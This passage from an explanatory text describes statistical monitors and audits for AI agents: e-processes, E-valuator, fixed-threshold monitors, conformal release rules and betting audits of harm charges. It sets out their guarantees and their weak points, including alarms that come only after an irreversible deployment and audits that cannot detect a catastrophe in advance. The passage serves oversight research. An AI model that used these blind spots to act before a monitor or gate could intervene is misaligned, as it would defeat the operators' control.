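4. So 20q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 5%. This is true for every n, so it also limits the probability of ever reaching $20.

The general rule is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a bettor starts with 1 unit of money, can't go into debt, and makes only fair or unfavorable bets, the probability of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α.

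*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) builds a theory of testing on such games. The bettor's wealth is a *test martingale* if every bet is fair, and a *test supermartingale* if some bets lose on average. An *e-process* is a broader kind of running score. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis under test is true, it averages at most 1 no matter when one stops. For example, suppose successful runs are either quick fixes or long rewrites, with different patterns of ratings. The bettor can play a separate game against each kind and report the smaller of the two wealths, which is an e-process for the hypothesis "this run will succeed".

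The multipliers in the example are *likelihood ratios*: 3 is 30% divided by 10%, and 7/9 is 70% divided by 90%. The wealth is therefore the probability of the ratings so far in a failing run, divided by their probability in a successful one. Ramdas and colleagues explain that no other bet makes the logarithm of the wealth grow faster on average when the run is failing. In this example, a failing run triggers the alarm after about 22 steps on average.

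### Comparison with a spending schedule

The operator could instead test the number of poor ratings after each step and divide the 5% among the tests, as a gate divides a harm budget among actions. The table shows how many poor ratings trigger an alarm under each method. The two equal splits use the median and 99th-percentile session lengths from Zhu and colleagues.

| Poor ratings needed | At step 10 | At step 20 | At step 100 |
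|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, alarm at $20 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| Equal split over 25 steps | 5 | 8 | No budget left |
| Inverse-square schedule | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| Equal split over 1,438 steps | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Average in a failing run | 3 | 6 | 30 |

An equal split requires a guess at the run's length. The inverse-square schedule doesn't, but it requires stronger evidence at each later step. The bettor doesn't need to know the length either, and uses the same $20 threshold throughout.

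The schedules look worse here partly because they rely on the union bound. Calculating the overlap between tests, as trial statisticians do, would lower their thresholds.

Betting can require more evidence than a single test at the end of a run. If the operator knew that the run would last exactly 20 steps and tested only at the end, five poor ratings would be enough, compared with six for the bettor. Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge that allowing a test to stop at any time may reduce its ability to detect a real problem.

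The bettor also has to guess how often failing runs get poor ratings. If the true rate were 15% instead of the guessed 30%, the bettor's money would tend to shrink, and most failing runs would go undetected. One remedy is to split the starting dollar among several bettors with different guesses and add up their money. Ville's inequality still applies to the total.

### How E-valuator turns scores into a bet

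Real verifier scores depend on each other, and nobody knows their exact probabilities. E-valuator (Sadhuka et al., ICML 2026) learns the likelihood ratio from past runs labeled as successful or unsuccessful, either by people or by checking against answer keys.

For each step t, it trains a simple classifier on the scores up to that step. The classifier estimates g, the probability that the run will succeed. If π is the share of past runs that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives the wealth:

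M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded. Before any scores arrive, g is 0.6 and the wealth is 1. If the scores lower g to 0.1, the wealth is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, which is below the alarm threshold of 20. If g falls to 0.05, the wealth is 19 × 1.5 = 28.5 and the monitor raises the alarm.

Comparing g directly with a 5% limit wouldn't control false alarms, even if g were perfectly calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that scores 99% of runs at 0.005 and the other 1% at 0.5, and is right about the probability of success in both groups. A rule that rejects every run scoring at most 0.01 would reject about half of all successful runs, rather than 1% of them, because about half are in the low-scoring group.

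The threshold of 1/α is valid only if the likelihood ratio is exact, but E-valuator estimates it. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recommend the threshold based on the highest warning scores in past successful runs, which corrects for errors in the estimate. They suggest 1/α for agents that may run for an arbitrarily long time.

### What E-valuator achieved

The tests used six datasets and three AI agents, with chess games between people as an additional case.

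| Dataset | Task | Agent | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math word problems | Aviary, which uses tools | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several facts | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | OctoTools, which uses tools | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| MATH | Harder math problems | Claude Sonnet 4 | A model trained to judge reasoning steps |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | The same kind of model |
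| Lichess | Online chess games | Human players | Stockfish, a chess program |

Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated each method on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, over 50 random splits. On the question-answering and math tasks, both versions of E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit. The table shows the HotpotQA results with a limit of 50%. *Power* is the share of failing runs that a method catches.

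| Method | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on calibrated verifier scores | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, threshold from past runs | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, threshold of 1/α | 21% | 62% |

A limit of 50% is far too loose for the shop, but the table shows how much power the cautious threshold loses on short runs. HotpotQA runs averaged 4.7 steps, so the wealth had little time to grow. In MedQA, where runs averaged 2.4 steps, the 1/α version raised false alarms in 4.5% of successful runs, even further below the 50% limit. Dividing the allowance equally among the steps was more conservative still.

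The chess games are a better guide to long runs, since many have more than 50 moves. In these games, the 1/α version exceeded its limit when the limit was low, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratio. This is worrying for coding agents because the estimated ratio may become less accurate as a run goes on, even though Ville's inequality holds for any length.

Stopping runs early also saved some computing. On MATH, the agent solved 58% of the problems without early stopping, using 333,283 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When E-valuator stopped runs that looked likely to fail, the agent solved 50% with about 81% of the tokens. This is a modest gain, since the agent used about 19% fewer tokens but also gave 14% fewer correct answers. Stopping runs with thresholds on the verifier's scores took more than 95% of the tokens to solve as many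 problems. On MMLU-Pro, the agent reached 50% accuracy with 233,324 tokens using E-valuator and over 250,000 using the score thresholds.

A few hundred labeled runs were enough for calibration. With only 100, the results varied more from one split to another.

### A simpler monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single fixed threshold on the verifier's score, calibrated on past runs. The comparison used math solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker Mistral model, and two collections of harmful conversations and outputs.

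The simple threshold did about as well as E-valuator overall and caught failures sooner. On the math problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while E-valuator caught more of them but much later. E-valuator's 1/α version also exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model, but the version calibrated on past runs stayed within them.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite about speed. On HotpotQA with a 40% limit, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for a calibrated threshold on the raw scores. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over failures that a monitor caught, which may explain part of the disagreement. An operator would benefit from trying both methods on past runs before choosing the more complicated one.

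The quality of the verifier mattered more than the statistical method. With false alarms limited to about 30% on the Mistral solutions, monitors caught over 90% of wrong answers when a specialized model supplied the scores, and around half when the scores came from the Mistral model's confidence in its own words. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proposes training the monitor for both false-alarm control and detection power from the start.

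A false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit missed failures. Schirmer and colleagues show that the operator can calibrate the simple threshold to limit missed failures instead, but this increases false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues say their test can also limit missed failures if the operator swaps the two hypotheses.

### A guarantee at every moment

A monitor can also use bets to decide when to let a system act. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital whose medical question-answering model is updated weekly. Its contract allows at most 5% of the answers it releases to fail a fixed check, such as a rule about drug doses. This limit must hold at every moment for this hospital's own answers, not just on average across many hospitals or over a long period.

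The method gives each answer a confidence score, based on how many of five sampled answers agree, and releases only answers beyond a cutoff. It runs a separate bet on each of 15 candidate cutoffs. Each bet is against the hypothesis that the cutoff is unsafe, meaning that at least 5% of the answers it would release fail the check. If the bettor stakes half the wealth each time, the wealth is multiplied by 1.025 when one of these answers passes and by 0.525 when one fails. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, this is a fair bet. At a lower rate, the wealth grows, and when it is large enough the method certifies the cutoff as safe. The method then uses the most permissive certified cutoff, or releases nothing if no cutoff is certified. A union bound limits the total risk of wrongly certifying any of the 15.

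With high probability, the guarantee holds at every moment of the run simultaneously, but it limits the failure rate only to α plus a margin. That margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers. It is about ten times larger after 100 answers than after 10,000, so the proof doesn't establish the contract's 5% limit early in a run. The bound also includes an allowance for drift in the model's behavior.

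Khosravi and Huo make several assumptions:

- The model and its confidence score stay fixed while it answers a question, and change only between rounds.
- A more permissive cutoff lets through answers that are at least as likely to fail.
- The safe cutoffs don't shift by more than the drift allowance.
- The check gives a definite pass or fail. Harm that it can't detect is outside the guarantee.

In tests on eight medical, legal, financial and scientific benchmarks, the method kept the observed failure rate within α throughout all 480 streams of answers. In the main comparison, which used limits between 5% and 25%, it released 53% of answers on average. Conformal risk control, the calibration method described earlier, also stayed within the limit, but it released no answers on six of the eight benchmarks.

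Khosravi and Huo then ran five live experiments in which they trained models further between rounds, with limits from 15% to 40%. In 100 repetitions made by reshuffling the answers, the method again had no violations and released at least half of the answers.

The method did less well when the questions were deliberately put in a difficult order. It had no violations in 160 such streams, but in 9 of the 16 settings it released nothing. This contradicts the paper's summary, which describes the method as the only one of the ten that stayed within the limit and kept working in every setting.

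Because the guarantee limits a proportion of answers, it can't replace a cap on the probability of losing the order records.

### Auditing the charges

The same kind of bet can test whether the charges in the ledger are high enough. *Defensive forecasting* describes the general game, in which a forecaster announces a probability, a skeptic bets at those odds, and the skeptic's capital measures how badly the forecaster has done. In an agent run, the charges serve as the forecaster's probabilities.

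Let H_i be 1 if action i caused harm and 0 if it didn't. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each action by

1 + λ(H_i − a_i)

where λ is the size of the bet. If the charge is honest, the probability of harm given the history is at most a_i. The average multiplier is then at most 1, so the bet is fair or losing. The wealth can't become negative as long as λ is no more than 1/a_i. By Ville's inequality, honest charges have at most a 5% chance of ever letting the wealth reach 20.

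Suppose the harm is a brief outage of the shop, which has its own, larger allowance. The agent has taken 1,000 actions with a charge of 0.001 each, so the ledger predicts at most one outage on average. There have been five. With λ = 4, each harmless action multiplies the wealth by 0.996 and each outage multiplies it by 4.996:

0.996^995 × 4.996^5 ≈ 58

The wealth is well above 20, so the auditor concludes that the charges are too low. If the outages came at actions 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, the wealth passed 20 at the fourth outage, and the operator could have raised the charges then.

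A λ of 4 is the best bet if the real risk is five times the charge. With λ = 1 the total would have reached only 12, and λ = 20 would have lost nearly everything on the harmless actions. The auditor can change λ during the audit, but only for actions whose outcomes are still unknown, because choosing the best value after seeing the outcomes would make false alarms more common. Dividing the initial stake equally among λ values of 1, 4 and 20 avoids having to choose one, and still gives a total of about 23.

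An alarm shows that some charges were probably too low, but not which ones. The absence of an alarm is even less informative. *Bet on Features* (2026) proves that a bettor with too little information may make no systematic gain even when the forecasts are wrong. Suppose, as in Wang's example, that half the actions are harmless and the other half have twice the charged risk. If the agent proposes both kinds equally often, a bettor who treats all actions alike gains nothing. An auditor who bets only on commands sent to the live database might find the problem. It therefore makes sense to run separate bets on different kinds of action and average their wealth.

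The audit also depends on complete records of harm. Each outage that the logs miss counts as a harmless action and lowers the wealth.

### Why the audit can't protect against a catastrophe

If the real risk is five times the charge, the auditor typically needs four or five harm events to reach 20, however small the charges are. Smaller charges lengthen the wait, from an average of somewhat under 1,000 actions with charges of 0.001 to nearly 100,000 with charges of 0.00001.

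A shop can tolerate four brief outages while it learns that its charges are too low, but not even one permanent loss of its order records. Until such a loss happens, every action is harmless, so the auditor's wealth can only fall from its initial value of 1, whatever the choice of λ.

A single catastrophe can trigger an alarm. If a run's charges total 1% and the auditor uses λ = 52, one catastrophe at the end of the run brings the wealth to about 31. An alarm is reasonable then, because an event with a probability of at most 1% has just occurred. But the alarm can't come before the catastrophe.

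The operator can still audit the more frequent events that lead to a catastrophe. The web agency would lose orders permanently only if a deployment deleted them and the backup failed. Deletions that the backup reversed would provide evidence of how often deployments delete orders. The agency could practice restoring copies of the database to estimate how often the backup fails. It would also have to test whether the two failures tend to happen together.

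### When the alarm comes too late

A valid monitor may still raise its alarm after an irreversible action. In the betting example, a failing run triggers the alarm after about 22 steps on average, but the agent may deploy at step 15. The 5% limit applies only to successful runs, so it would still hold if every alarm on a failing run came after the orders were gone.

Charging an action before it takes effect avoids this delay. The gate can also use the monitor's wealth earlier than the alarm does, for example by sending a deployment to a person whenever the wealth is above 3. By Ville's inequality, up to a third of successful runs might reach that level, so the reviewer would see many harmless requests. That may be worthwhile for a few irreversible actions, but not for every edit. If the agent's first action deletes the records, the monitor has no earlier result to use, so only the gate can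 prevent the loss.
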